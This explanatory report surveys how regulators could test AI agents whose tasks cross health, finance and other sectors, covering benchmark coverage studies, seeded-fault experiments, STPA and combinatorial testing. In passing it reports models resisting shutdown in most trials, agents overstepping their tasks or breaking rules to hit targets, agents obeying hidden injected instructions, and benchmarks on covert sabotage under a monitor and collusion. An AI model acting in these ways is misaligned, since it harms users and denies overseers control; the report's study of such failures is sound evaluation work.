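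A tester who starts from one company's policy could therefore cover everything in it and still miss unfair market practices. Testing against the full list of 314 could also miss cross-sector failures, because the list sorts risks by kind of harm. The heart scan that reached an insurer would fall under privacy, and a tester could mark privacy as covered without sending any data from a hospital to an insurer.

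The EU has a shorter list in its code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The code is voluntary, but companies that follow it are legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the AI Act, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. It requires providers of the most advanced models to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It also lists capabilities (things a model can do) and propensities (things it tends to do) that could contribute to these risks.

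### 194,955 benchmark questions

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) sorted 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the code's 13 capabilities and nine propensities. Experts labelled 597 by hand. The researchers then compared three language models with the experts and had the best one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label the whole set. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

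| Capability or propensity | Questions | Average share of a benchmark's relevant questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Manipulating or deceiving people | 642 | 0.9% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| Acting autonomously | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
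| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |

The shares are averages across the six benchmarks, which keeps the largest benchmark from dominating. They add up to more than 100% because one question can count under several headings.

The zeros are less alarming than they look because they depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Nearly 90% of the questions come from MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions, and BBQ, a test of social bias. A history exam question isn't designed to test whether a model can hide its actions from a supervisor.

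Prandi and colleagues chose mainly from benchmarks that five large developers mention in their public reports, and left out tests of coding and mathematics. Their table of commonly used benchmarks includes SecureBio, which OpenAI and Anthropic both used, but it isn't among the six they chose. Including it would probably have raised the count for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities above 17. The researchers acknowledge that other safety tests exist and that companies also commission confidential ones. Their choice is reasonable for their aim of comparing the code with the evidence that companies usually publish.

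*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) later cited the zeros as if they applied to benchmarks in general, and raised the possibility that no existing benchmark can provide the evidence the law requires. The zeros come from only six benchmarks, so they can't establish that.

The high coverage figures can mislead too. Prandi and colleagues also grouped the capabilities and propensities under the code's four main risks, and arrived at 88.2% coverage for harmful manipulation and 0.4% for loss of control. But almost all of the 88.2% comes from questions about hallucination and bias. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, because the study counts a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, even though such a mistake isn't manipulation. Only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the total, concern manipulation or deception.

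Even when a benchmark exists, developers may not publish a result. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that accompanied new models and 248 later sources. Developers reported little about social impacts, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact was declining. Outside researchers tested for bias more thoroughly, but they can't reliably find out how much computing infrastructure a developer used. Some requirements also have no public benchmark. COMPL-AI links only 12 of its 18 requirements to one, according to *VERA* (2026).

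### What newer agent tests have added

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) surveys 40 benchmarks, published between April 2023 and March 2026, that test agents that can act, usually with software tools. It marks each benchmark against ten kinds of risk. Nine benchmarks focus on interactions between agents, seven on memory, six on autonomy and human control, and six on privacy. Three to five focus on each of direct misuse, hidden instructions, tool errors, misaligned goals and harm to the agent's surroundings. None focuses on robustness, which includes behaving consistently when the wording changes.

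These tests cover most of the categories where Bench-2-CoP found no tests. RepliBench has 86 tasks that test whether an agent could copy itself to other computers. SHADE-Arena tests whether an agent can carry out hidden sabotage while a monitor watches. ColludeBench and Colosseum test for collusion between agents. Another group ran more than 100,000 trials of whether models resist being shut down, and found that Grok 4 did so in 97% of its trials. The survey describes no test of automated AI research, but such a test would probably fall among the benchmarks it excludes, those that measure only how capable an agent is.

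Some of the marks overstate what the benchmarks cover. The dedicated memory benchmarks test whether an attacker can plant something harmful in an agent's memory or documents, but the memories that raised the woman's premium were true and nobody had attacked her agent. The category for environmental risks consists almost entirely of tests on household robots, so it would not detect the retail assistant's extra van journeys. Of the 40 benchmarks, 24 measure only safety, so an agent could do well on them by refusing every task.

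A model's score also depends on how a question is worded. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) took 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks that together cover the EU code's four main risks. They varied each item in four ways, including its wording and framing, and also placed it in a simulated work setting. Scoring each item by the model's worst answer instead of its average lowered the scores of the 18 models tested by 14 to 37 points out of 100.

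Some of that fall is inevitable, because the worst of several answers can't be better than the average. A human check also found that 17% of the sampled changes no longer tested the original harm. Even so, a tester who uses only one wording for each risk could easily miss a failure that another wording would reveal.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test known risks with preset triggers, while only two look for failures that nobody had anticipated. Of the 210, 72 specify which risks they leave out. A regulator that built a module from the other 138 would have to work out the omissions itself.

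### Same risk, opposite results

Li and colleagues also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks to see whether the models ranked in a similar order on each. AgentHarm gives the agent a harmful task. AgentDojo and InjecAgent hide an attacker's instructions in material the agent reads. ODCV-Bench gives the agent a performance target that is easier to reach by breaking the rules. The table shows how often four of the 12 models behaved unsafely.

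| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

The researchers summarised the agreement with a statistic called Kendall's W. To calculate it, they rank the models on each benchmark and add up each model's ranks. If the benchmarks agree, the safest model has a very low total and the least safe a very high one. If they don't, the totals bunch together. For m benchmarks and n models without ties,

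W = 12S ÷ [m²(n³ − n)]

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every model has the same total.

Li and colleagues compared how four benchmarks ranked the 11 models with complete results and found a Kendall's W, a measure of agreement, of 0.10. Four random rankings would average 0.25 and would reach at least 0.10 about 94% of the time (p = 0.94), so the benchmarks agreed no better than chance.

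This is weaker evidence against the benchmarks than it looks. A model that refuses harmful requests may not be especially good at spotting hidden instructions, so rankings for different risks could reasonably differ. Ten of the 11 models also tied at 0% on InjecAgent, which left almost nothing to rank. On AgentHarm, the difference between 4% and 6% is one task out of 50.

The disagreement between AgentDojo and InjecAgent is harder to dismiss, because both test whether models follow hidden instructions. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed them in practically every AgentDojo attack and in none of the InjecAgent attacks. A coverage matrix would mark both benchmarks in the same row, even though a regulator would pass all three models using InjecAgent and fail them using AgentDojo.

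The 100% figures are surprising enough to raise doubts about how the researchers ran AgentDojo. Li and colleagues think the weakness is real, partly because the models performed similarly across most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. But a setup mistake could have affected all the workplaces in the same way. The models are also no longer the latest, so the rates are weak evidence about today's agents.

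### From covering a rule to catching a fault

*REGATTA* (Luong and Sanyal, 2026) comes closest to examining what a regulator's module would contain. It starts from legal requirements in five combinations of industry and country: financial technology, insurance and health care in the US, and banking and insurance in Vietnam. Each combination has 25 requirements, such as filing a report when a cash transaction exceeds $10,000, and five seeded faults, which are defects deliberately put into an agent. For example, one faulty agent uses a reporting threshold of $15,000.

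Three language models then wrote 180 test suites of 30 scenarios each. The researchers calculated three scores for every suite:

- Coverage = (1/25) × Σᵣ maxₛ C(s, r)
- Design-stage detection = (1/5) × Σ_f maxₛ D(s, f)
- Execution-stage detection = (1/5) × Σ_f maxₛ E(s, f)

Here C(s, r) is 1 if scenario s tests requirement r, and 0 otherwise. D(s, f) is 1 if an AI judge predicts from reading the scenario that it would expose fault f. E(s, f) is 1 if the judge finds fault f in the answer of a faulty agent that runs the scenario. The maximum means one successful scenario is enough to cover a requirement or fault. If a suite tests nine requirements, is predicted to expose three faults and exposes two when run, it scores 0.36, 0.6 and 0.4.

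On average, a suite covered 34% of its requirements. Twenty-two of the 125 requirements were missing from every suite, including disclosures of the cost of credit, notices to people refused credit, and banks' capital ratios. Thirty scenarios would have been enough to give each of the 25 requirements its own, but the models repeatedly covered money laundering and privacy. Luong and Sanyal did not include the checklist in the background material they gave the models, so a regulator could probably improve coverage by providing it.

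Better coverage would not necessarily improve detection. In the table, the first number is the detection rate at the design stage, and the second is the rate when the scenarios ran.

| Seeded fault | Suites by Claude Sonnet 4 | Suites by Qwen 2.5 | Suites by Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing regulation | 0.87 → 0.95 | 0.78 → 0.98 | 0.82 → 0.95 |
| Wrong threshold | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.32 → 0.72 | 0.62 → 0.57 |
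| Wrong metric | 0.20 → 0.38 | 0.22 → 0.40 | 0.18 → 0.43 |
| Agent oversteps its role | 0.45 → 0.32 | 0.17 → 0.35 | 0.32 → 0.18 |
| Weakness to adversarial inputs | 0.67 → 0.20 | 0.30 → 0.17 | 0.70 → 0.28 |

The suites easily found missing regulations, because almost any question on the subject shows that the agent lacks a function the law requires. They found faulty metrics more often than the judge predicted, because a wrong calculation also affects answers to other questions. But when an agent overstepped its role, the suites exposed the fault at most 35% of the time. This fault is closest to what OpenAI's agents did when they went beyond their tasks.

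The rate for Claude Sonnet 4's suites fell from 0.67 to 0.20 for weaknesses to adversarial inputs. Someone who read only the scenarios would have thought the suites were much stronger than they were.

Part of that fall may have come from the judge crediting scenarios with exposing faults when they hadn't. A financial expert reviewed 25 credited cases and rejected seven (28%). Those cases came from the other two models' suites, so they are only a rough guide. But if 28% of the credits behind the 0.67 were also wrong, the rate would drop to about 0.48, still more than twice 0.20. The agent may also have ignored some of its instructions to be vulnerable, in which case those scenarios had no fault to expose. The researchers didn't run an agent without faults for comparison.

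A later repeat of part of the experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the 36 suites for US insurance. Two runs of the same suite agreed 91.7% of the time on whether it exposed a fault, so the agent behaved fairly consistently. The prediction from reading the scenarios matched the runs only 53.6% of the time, about what chance would produce. If that holds elsewhere, a regulator can't approve a module just by reading its scenarios, and someone has to run them on an agent known to be faulty.

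### When the tests have the wrong rules

The requirements themselves also had problems. After the main experiment, Luong and Sanyal used AI agents to check all 125 against the official sources. They found that:

- 24 misstated the rule in force
- 46 others cited outdated or incorrect sources
- 31 relied only on sources that were non-binding or that the researchers couldn't identify or verify
- 24 had no problems

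Seven of the 25 seeded faults also misstated their rule. One of the researchers reviewed the requirements that the AI agents had flagged as misstating the rule, but nobody checked the 24 clean ones by hand and no lawyer reviewed the audit, so the true number of mistakes could be higher or lower.

A test with the wrong rule can fail an agent that follows the law and pass one that breaks it. In a coverage matrix, it would look the same as a correct one. Regulators should make fewer of these mistakes, because they know their own rules and often wrote them. But they would have to update their modules whenever the rules changed, and a company reusing an old module might not notice that it's out of date.

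### What a mark should mean

Software engineers have a similar problem with coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs. A test can run a faulty line and still miss the fault if it doesn't check the right result. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites a study by Inozemtseva and Holmes, which found that coverage is only weakly related to how well tests work after controlling for the number of tests.

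A newer study found coverage more useful in one situation. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, had 11 language models write 101,123 tests for Java programs with known bugs. Coverage was a useful sign of quality when the models started from correct code and the tests were meant to catch later mistakes, but it was unreliable when the code might already contain a bug. A regulator examining a new agent is in the second situation because it doesn't know whether the agent is safe. Agents aren't Java programs, but REGATTA's results suggest the same conclusion.

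A mark in a coverage matrix usually shows only that a test addresses a topic in some way. A regulator needs more information to know whether the test would find a failure.

*AgentAtlas* (2026) uses a better scale in an audit of 15 agent benchmarks. A benchmark gets a 0 for something it doesn't test, a 1 for something its tasks may involve but don't score, and a 2 for something it scores directly. Nine of the 15 get a 2 for tool use, but only one gets a 2 for memory. Most of MMLU's contribution to hallucination coverage would probably get a 1. A regulator could add a 3 for tests that have exposed a known fault in a running agent. The regulator would still have to read each benchmark's definitions, because *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) found that benchmarks often use the same name for measurements that aren't comparable.

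Luong and Sanyal's table has no row for failures between sectors, and a finer scale wouldn't fix that. They score each combination of industry and country separately, which is sensible because the laws differ and an average would hide large differences. In US financial technology, for instance, detection fell from 0.56 at the design stage to 0.34 when the scenarios ran, while it rose in both Vietnamese industries.

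REGATTA has separate requirements, scenarios and faults for US health care and US insurance. Every fault belongs to a single industry, though testers could seed one that spans both, such as an agent that still has access to a patient's health record when it renews her insurance.

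## How can untested combinations of sectors be found in advance?

A tester can seed a fault that spans health care and insurance only after thinking to combine the two sectors. Three methods make finding such combinations less dependent on luck. An ownership matrix shows which known risks nobody tests for. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method, traces how a system can cause harm even when each part works as intended. Combinatorial testing picks a small set of tests that includes every pairing of sectors.

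### Who owns each risk?

An ownership matrix has a row for each risk and columns for who has the legal power to act on it, who has a test for it, and who has run that test on the system in question. Regulators should take the rows from a broad list that someone else compiled, because if they write their own, they will probably start from their own remits.

The AI Risk Repository is a good source of risks to check for. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, it contains more than 1,700 risks from 74 existing frameworks, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The subdomains include environmental harm and multi-agent risks, which a set of sector modules could easily leave out.

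But 24 rows are too few, because the heart scan problem would be hidden in a general row for privacy, as it could be in the AIR 2024 list. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) has a useful rule for choosing the size of a row. It splits a risk if assessing it would take two different methods, and merges two risks if testers would always test them together. Ordinary leaks and the heart scan problem should therefore have separate rows, because a tester can look for ordinary leaks in a single insurance form, but finding the heart scan problem takes a hospital booking followed by a renewal.

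Here is part of a matrix for the woman's agent, using the three invented modules that it passed earlier:

| Risk | Who has legal power? | Who has a test? | Who has run it on this agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes something false on an insurance form | FCA | Finance module | Finance testers |
| The agent sends an insurer unnecessary details from a profile | ICO | Data protection module | Data protection testers |
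| The agent carries a fact from a hospital booking into an insurance form | ICO and FCA | Nobody | Nobody |
| Patients' agents compete for appointments and urgent cases wait | A health regulator, over the clinic | Academic researchers | Nobody |
| The agent's computing causes pollution | No regulator in the stack | Nobody | Nobody |

The last three rows need different remedies. The stack needs another authority for pollution. The ICO and the FCA already have powers over the insurance form, so one of them has to write a test. Researchers have already built a test with a shared clinic calendar, and someone could adapt it to this agent.

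The final column should also record the test conditions, because an entry of "tested, no leaks" could refer to only the easiest condition. Galdon Clavell and colleagues cite published results for an early version of GPT-4, which disclosed email addresses in none of the trials when the prompt contained no example of a disclosure, in 51% when it contained one, and in 84% when it contained three.

### What existing matrices show

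Several groups have filled in something like the legal column. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 laws, standards, declarations and company policies against 29 risks. A document got 0 if it didn't mention a risk and 3 if it had specific provisions and a way to enforce them. The average score was 0.64, and eleven risks scored close to zero across all the documents.

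Economic and systemic risks had the lowest average score, at 0.30, compared with 1.04 for alignment and control. Franklin argues that rules follow the tools institutions already have, such as safety evaluations, while risks that need several kinds of institution to act together get less attention. If so, cross-sector failures are probably among the neglected risks. But the scores are one person's judgement and mostly cover documents written specifically about AI. A risk that scored zero could still be covered by a general law on consumer protection or personal data.

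A larger project used a language model to classify more than 950 documents. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that multi-agent risks were among the three least covered subdomains. They were still near the bottom in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, which covers more than 1,000 documents. Most of these documents are American, and the researchers don't trust the model's results for one of the 24 subdomains, "governance failure". The finding about multi-agent risks is plausible, but it is weak evidence about any particular country's laws.

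None of these projects shows who has a test, but they do show why a cell in the legal column should name a specific authority. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts how responsible seven groups were for addressing each of the repository's risks. The experts gave the group that combined governments, regulators and standards bodies a typical score of 4 or 5 out of 5 for most risks. Copying those answers into an ownership matrix would fill nearly every legal cell without showing whether the ICO or the FCA should act.

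The study is more useful for deciding where to start. Its experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors, so a regulator with little time could begin with the untested combinations that include any of these.

### Risks that have no row

An ownership matrix can't reveal a risk that isn't on its list. Galdon Clavell and colleagues checked their own list against twelve risk areas named by NIST, the US standards agency. Their list covered seven directly and four partly, but had a gap for intellectual property. A regulator could compare its own list with any second list in the same way.

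This works only if the two lists have different omissions. Franklin found that autonomous agents fitted none of the 29 risks, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues found that the main binding frameworks predate agents or appeared just as agents were emerging. Lists also grow quickly. The AI Risk Repository grew from about 770 risks in August 2024 to more than 1,700 by December 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). Part of that growth came from reading more documents, so the number of dangers didn't necessarily double, but a list that looks complete now may look incomplete within a year.

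Outsiders can't fully check the Eticas list either. Eticas sells AI audits, has published only 32 of its 70 subcategories, and keeps private most of its detail on how each risk arises. In one published example, it lists four ways sensitive information can leak and has tests for two of them. The untested ones include contamination between customers, which Eticas keeps on the list as a visible gap.

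A more basic weakness of the hospital booking row is that somebody had to know about the heart scan problem to write it. STPA is a way to find such problems.

### Tracing a harm across a hand-off

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the cars were moving with their engines off, so the devices disabled them. The devices and the ferries had all worked as designed, but nobody could drive the cars off, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

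With STPA, analysts look for problems like this by starting with the losses people want to prevent and working back to the interactions that could cause them. A small group could try its four steps on the woman's agent in an afternoon.

The first step is to name the losses. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, suggest listing everyone the agent affects and what each of them values, then turning each value into a loss. The woman values her privacy and a fair premium. The hospital wants patients to be honest with their doctors, and the insurer wants truthful answers to the questions it asks. The losses include a higher premium because of a fact she didn't choose to share, a patient who hides symptoms next time, and a policy based on a missing answer.

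The group also names hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss. One hazard here is that the agent still has details from the health record while it writes to the insurer.

Next, the group draws who controls what, with an arrow down for each instruction or permission and an arrow up for each piece of feedback. The woman instructs the agent. The hospital's system lets the agent read her record, the insurer's form determines what it must supply, and the agent's developer decides what it remembers. Higher up, a health regulator supervises the hospital, the FCA supervises the insurer, and the ICO has powers over both.

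The drawing makes missing arrows easy to spot, such as the lack of feedback to the hospital about what the agent does with the record after the booking. A drawing of the hospital alone would end at the booking, and one of the insurer alone would begin with the form, so neither would show this gap.

The third step is to go through each action and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. Each unsafe action then becomes a requirement when the group turns it round:

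| How an action can be unsafe | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't take it when needed | It leaves out an answer that the insurer requires | It answers every required question truthfully |
| The agent takes it when it causes harm | It mentions the heart scan in an optional box | It volunteers health details only with the woman's approval |
| The agent takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order | It submits the form before the woman has read it | It shows her the form and waits |
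| The action stops too soon or goes on too long | It can still read the health record after the booking | Its access ends when the booking is complete |

An agent that never mentioned health would meet the second requirement but fail the first, so a useful test must include one form that asks about the scan and one that doesn't.

The last step is to find out why an unsafe action might happen. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software was supposed to shut down the engines on landing. Sensors in the legs falsely signalled a landing as the legs unfolded, so the software shut down the engines while the craft was still 40 metres up.

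The agent could have a similar problem. Its memory might store the scan without recording that it came from a hospital booking, or its permission to read the record might never have expired. A developer might also have trained it to fill in as many boxes as possible.

A tester can check each possible cause. For example, they could run the booking and the renewal with a memory that records the source of each fact, then repeat them with a memory that doesn't. If the agent mentions the scan much more often without the source records, the developer knows to fix the memory.

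### STPA on AI systems

Doshi and colleagues applied an adapted version of STPA to a calendar agent. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails colleagues about the appointment. No attacker is involved. The analysis led to requirements that emails include only essential details and that all attendees hear promptly about a change.

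The researchers turned these into rules that separate software could enforce. They then built a simplified model of the agent and used a program called Alloy to search every sequence of steps up to a certain length. Alloy soon found a sequence that leaked private information when the rules were left out, but found none when they were included, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This is good evidence that the rules fit together, but the researchers hadn't yet enforced them on a running agent. The rules also depend on labels that correctly mark which information is private.

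Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with one job because they consider it hard to write precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent. This is a serious limitation for cross-sector testing. Regulators could partly avoid it by analysing one journey at a time, such as a booking followed by a renewal, but they would need another way to choose which journeys to analyse.

Other researchers have used STPA to study how people could lose control of AI systems. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that STPA identified causes that a less structured analysis may miss. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) used it to derive constraints, including one that safeguards must always match the deployed model's actual capabilities. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors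 Leading to Loss of Control*, applied it to an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI to monitor chats. They say they haven't fully addressed systems with several AI agents or with no single controller, and a market of rival pricing agents fits both descriptions.

How much STPA finds depends on the people who use it. If they forget the insurer, they will draw no arrow to it and find no unsafe action there. They can also miss a loss that none of them cares about, which is a good reason to invite people from both sectors. STPA also doesn't estimate how likely its scenarios are.

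Leveson and Thomas report that STPA found every scenario that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. They advocate the method, and their examples come mainly from aircraft and other conventional machinery. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) calls STPA labour-intensive and presents a tool in which language models do some of the work. This could make it practical to analyse hundreds of journeys, but someone would still have to check what the models left out, which is difficult even for human analysts. Thomas's slides on the final step, *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025), describe a newer procedure whose goals include a way to review completeness and find gaps.

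### Sixteen tests for every pair

Combinatorial testing doesn't require anyone to predict a particular harm. Testers list the factors that might matter, give each a few values, and choose tests that combine the values efficiently. For the woman's agent, they might choose these five:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Sector where the task starts | Health, finance, shopping, state benefits |
| Sector where the action lands | Health, finance, shopping, state benefits |
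| What the agent carries over | A guess, a fact, money, a permission |
| Time between the two steps | None, a day, a month, a year |
| What the agent encounters | Nothing unusual, an optional box, a refusal, a hidden instruction |

Five factors with four values each give 4⁵, or 1,024, possible combinations, but testers can cover every pair of values with far fewer tests. There are ten ways to pick two of the five factors, and each gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, for a total of 160 pairs. Each test covers ten pairs, so at least 16 tests are needed, and 16 are enough if no pair repeats.

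The grid below is one such set. Each cell is a test. The row gives the sector where the task starts, and the column gives the sector where the action takes effect.

| Starts in | Lands in health | Lands in finance | Lands in shopping | Lands in benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Guess, no gap, nothing unusual | Fact, a month, hidden instruction | Money, a year, optional box | Permission, a day, refusal |
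| Finance | Fact, a day, optional box | Guess, a year, refusal | Permission, a month, nothing unusual | Money, no gap, hidden instruction |
| Shopping | Money, a month, refusal | Permission, no gap, optional box | Guess, a day, hidden instruction | Fact, a year, nothing unusual |
| Benefits | Permission, a year, hidden instruction | Money, a day, nothing unusual | Fact, no gap, refusal | Guess, a month, optional box |

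In the first cell of the third row, for example, a shop refunds a purchase. A month later, the agent tries to pay a clinic with the money, and the clinic's website rejects the payment. A tester would check whether the agent reports the rejection or looks for a way around it.

Any two values from different factors in the grid, such as "money" and "a year", occur together in exactly one cell. A set of tests that includes every such pair at least once is called a covering array. Free software such as NIST's ACTS can build these arrays, including for combinations of up to six values.

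Four single-sector modules would test only tasks that start and end in the same sector, which account for four of the 16 pairs of sectors. More tests of the same kind wouldn't cover the other 12. If each module ran all 64 combinations of the other three factors, the resulting 256 tests would cover 148 of the 160 pairs of factor values, or 92.5%. The 12 missing pairs would be exactly those in which the agent crosses from one sector to another.

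The choice of factors matters as much as the number of tests. If the testers had used a single factor called "sector", they could have covered every pair of values without crossing a sector boundary. How testers divide a situation into factors determines what their coverage guarantees, and *M³-Test* (2026) makes this general point about AI models that answer questions about images.

### When pairs are not enough

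The 16 tests could still miss the heart scan. That harm needs four values together: the task starts in health, the action lands in finance, the agent carries a fact, and it encounters an optional box. The grid's test from health to finance has the first three, but its agent encounters a hidden instruction instead of an optional box.

Covering every combination of three values takes at least 4³ = 64 tests, because any three factors have 64 combinations and each test contains only one of them. For these five factors, 64 tests are enough. Covering every combination of four values takes 256 tests. Testers could therefore guarantee a test of the heart scan with the same number of tests that four thorough single-sector modules would run.

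Larger problems usually take more tests than the theoretical minimum. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, consider a device with 20 inputs and ten values for each. Covering every pair of values would take at least 100 tests, and one tool covered them in 180. Covering every combination of four would take at least 10,000, and they estimate that 20,000 might be a reasonable number in practice.

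The need for this effort depends on how many factors it takes to trigger a failure. Kuhn and colleagues, from NIST and NASA, studied 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. In all the software they reviewed, no failure needed more than six factors, and most needed only one.

Medical device failures were even simpler. Of 109 recalls with enough information to analyse, 97% involved flaws that testing every pair would have caught. Kuhn (2012), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, gives the example of a device that failed when someone set the altitude adjustment to zero and the flow to less than 2.2 litres a minute. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, later work on thousands of failure reports found no failure that involved more than six interacting factors.

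An older case is closer to an AI agent: NASA's Deep Space 1 mission used software that planned spacecraft operations without human intervention. Kuhn and colleagues cite a study in which testing every pair found more than 80% of certain planning bugs but only about half of the bugs in the engine and the interfaces. Cross-sector failures also happen at the interfaces between systems, so the lower figure may be the better guide. However, the study covered only one program, which worked very differently from a language model.

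### Why AI agents are harder to cover

Combinatorial testing, like an ownership matrix, can't find a risk that depends on something missing from the list. The five factors don't include the number of agents, so all 1,024 tests could pass even if patients' agents fail to give urgent cases priority at a shared clinic. It would also be sensible to add a factor for how vulnerable the user is. STPA's drawings and lists of causes can suggest missing factors.

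A single value can hide problems too. Kuhn and colleagues assume that testers can group inputs into classes whose members all behave alike, but "a fact" might be a heart scan or a new address. The studies of benchmark questions found that even the same fact can produce different behaviour when the wording changes.

Ordinary software also usually gives the same answer when a test is repeated, but an AI agent may not. If a combination makes the agent fail one time in ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem. Testers need 29 runs to reduce that chance below 5%, or 464 runs for all 16 cells of the grid. To show that the failure rate in each cell is at most about 1%, they would need 300 clean runs per cell, or 4,800 in total.

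Testers would also have to repeat some of this work when the developer changed the model behind the agent. *AgentAssay* (2026) counts the model among the things tests should cover, because the same agent can behave very differently with a different model. Testers could make the model a sixth factor, but they would then need more than 16 tests to cover every pair of values, with four values for each factor.

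A further difficulty is that the approach may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events, as Kuhn and colleagues warn. The grid includes two steps, but an agent might read a health record, update a calendar and chat with its user for a month before opening the insurance form. Testers could add the intermediate steps as factors, but this would require more tests.

Researchers have adapted combinatorial testing to neural networks. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a system that combines objects into artificial pictures covering every combination of labels up to a chosen size. It then checks whether an image classifier finds all the objects. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that combinatorial testing rests on the assumption that most failures involve only a few factors. Nobody has yet shown how well this assumption holds for general-purpose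 agents working across regulated sectors. Once there are enough detailed incident reports, a reasonable way to find out would be to count the factors behind known failures, as Kuhn and colleagues did.

Finally, a covering array only lists which combinations to run. To decide what counts as a failure, testers need requirements such as those in the STPA table.

Testers who can't run every test can run the most important ones first, a use of combinatorial testing that *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) describes. For a stack that already has single-sector modules, the most important tests are the 12 in which the agent crosses from one sector to another.

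## How can the failures a test suite still misses be estimated?

Adding those 12 tests would narrow the gap between sectors, but regulators would still want to know how many failures the stack misses. They can estimate the number by planting faults of their own or by comparing what independent teams find. They can also look for whole kinds of failure that the stack overlooks by replaying past incidents, stress-testing several sectors together, or letting an AI system search for problems.

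### Faults that need two sectors to show

The faults that Luong and Sanyal planted in AI agents each belonged to one industry. Testing a whole stack also requires faults that single-sector tests would miss, such as these:

| Seeded fault | What single-sector tests find | A test that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent treats consent to read a health record for a booking as consent to use it for insurance | It had consent for the booking, and the insurance form is true | A hospital booking, then an insurance renewal |
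| The agent stores a guess about a customer as a fact | Its shopping recommendations are sensible, and the policy suits the applicant described | A purchase of glucose tablets, then an application for travel insurance |
| The agent restarts a monthly £200 spending limit in each sector | It never spends more than £200 in any one sector | A £150 shop order and a £150 clinic bill in the same month |

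Suppose testers plant 20 such faults, one at a time, and the stack finds eight, or 40%. It also finds six real cross-sector failures. If real failures are as easy to find as planted ones, the agent has about 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15 of them, and the stack has missed nine. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted faults, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 19% to 64%, which would put the total between about nine and 31.

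The estimate is also likely to be too low, because people plant only faults they can imagine, and those are probably easier to catch than the ones they can't. Having someone other than the test writers plant the faults would help.

Luong and Sanyal's method would need some changes to work for cross-sector faults. They put all five of an industry's faults into the agent's instructions at once, and each scenario was a single exchange. That saves time, but the faults can affect one another, and a single exchange can't reveal a permission that outlasts its task. Testers would have to alter the agent's memory and permissions as well as its instructions, and run longer scenarios. They would also need to run the same scenarios on a copy of the agent without the planted faults, because if that copy fails too, the planted fault may not be the cause.

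The scenarios also need care, because a scenario can touch on a fault's topic without forcing a faulty agent to act differently from a correct one. That was usually why the financial expert who checked some of Luong and Sanyal's results rejected a scenario. For example, both agents might fill in an insurance form identically if it has no optional box.

### Replaying past incidents

Real incidents have an advantage over planted faults because nobody designed them with a test in mind. A tester could take a case from a public collection such as the AI Incident Database and work out what the agent was asked to do, what it could access and where it went wrong. The tester could then check which module, if any, the agent would have failed before its release.

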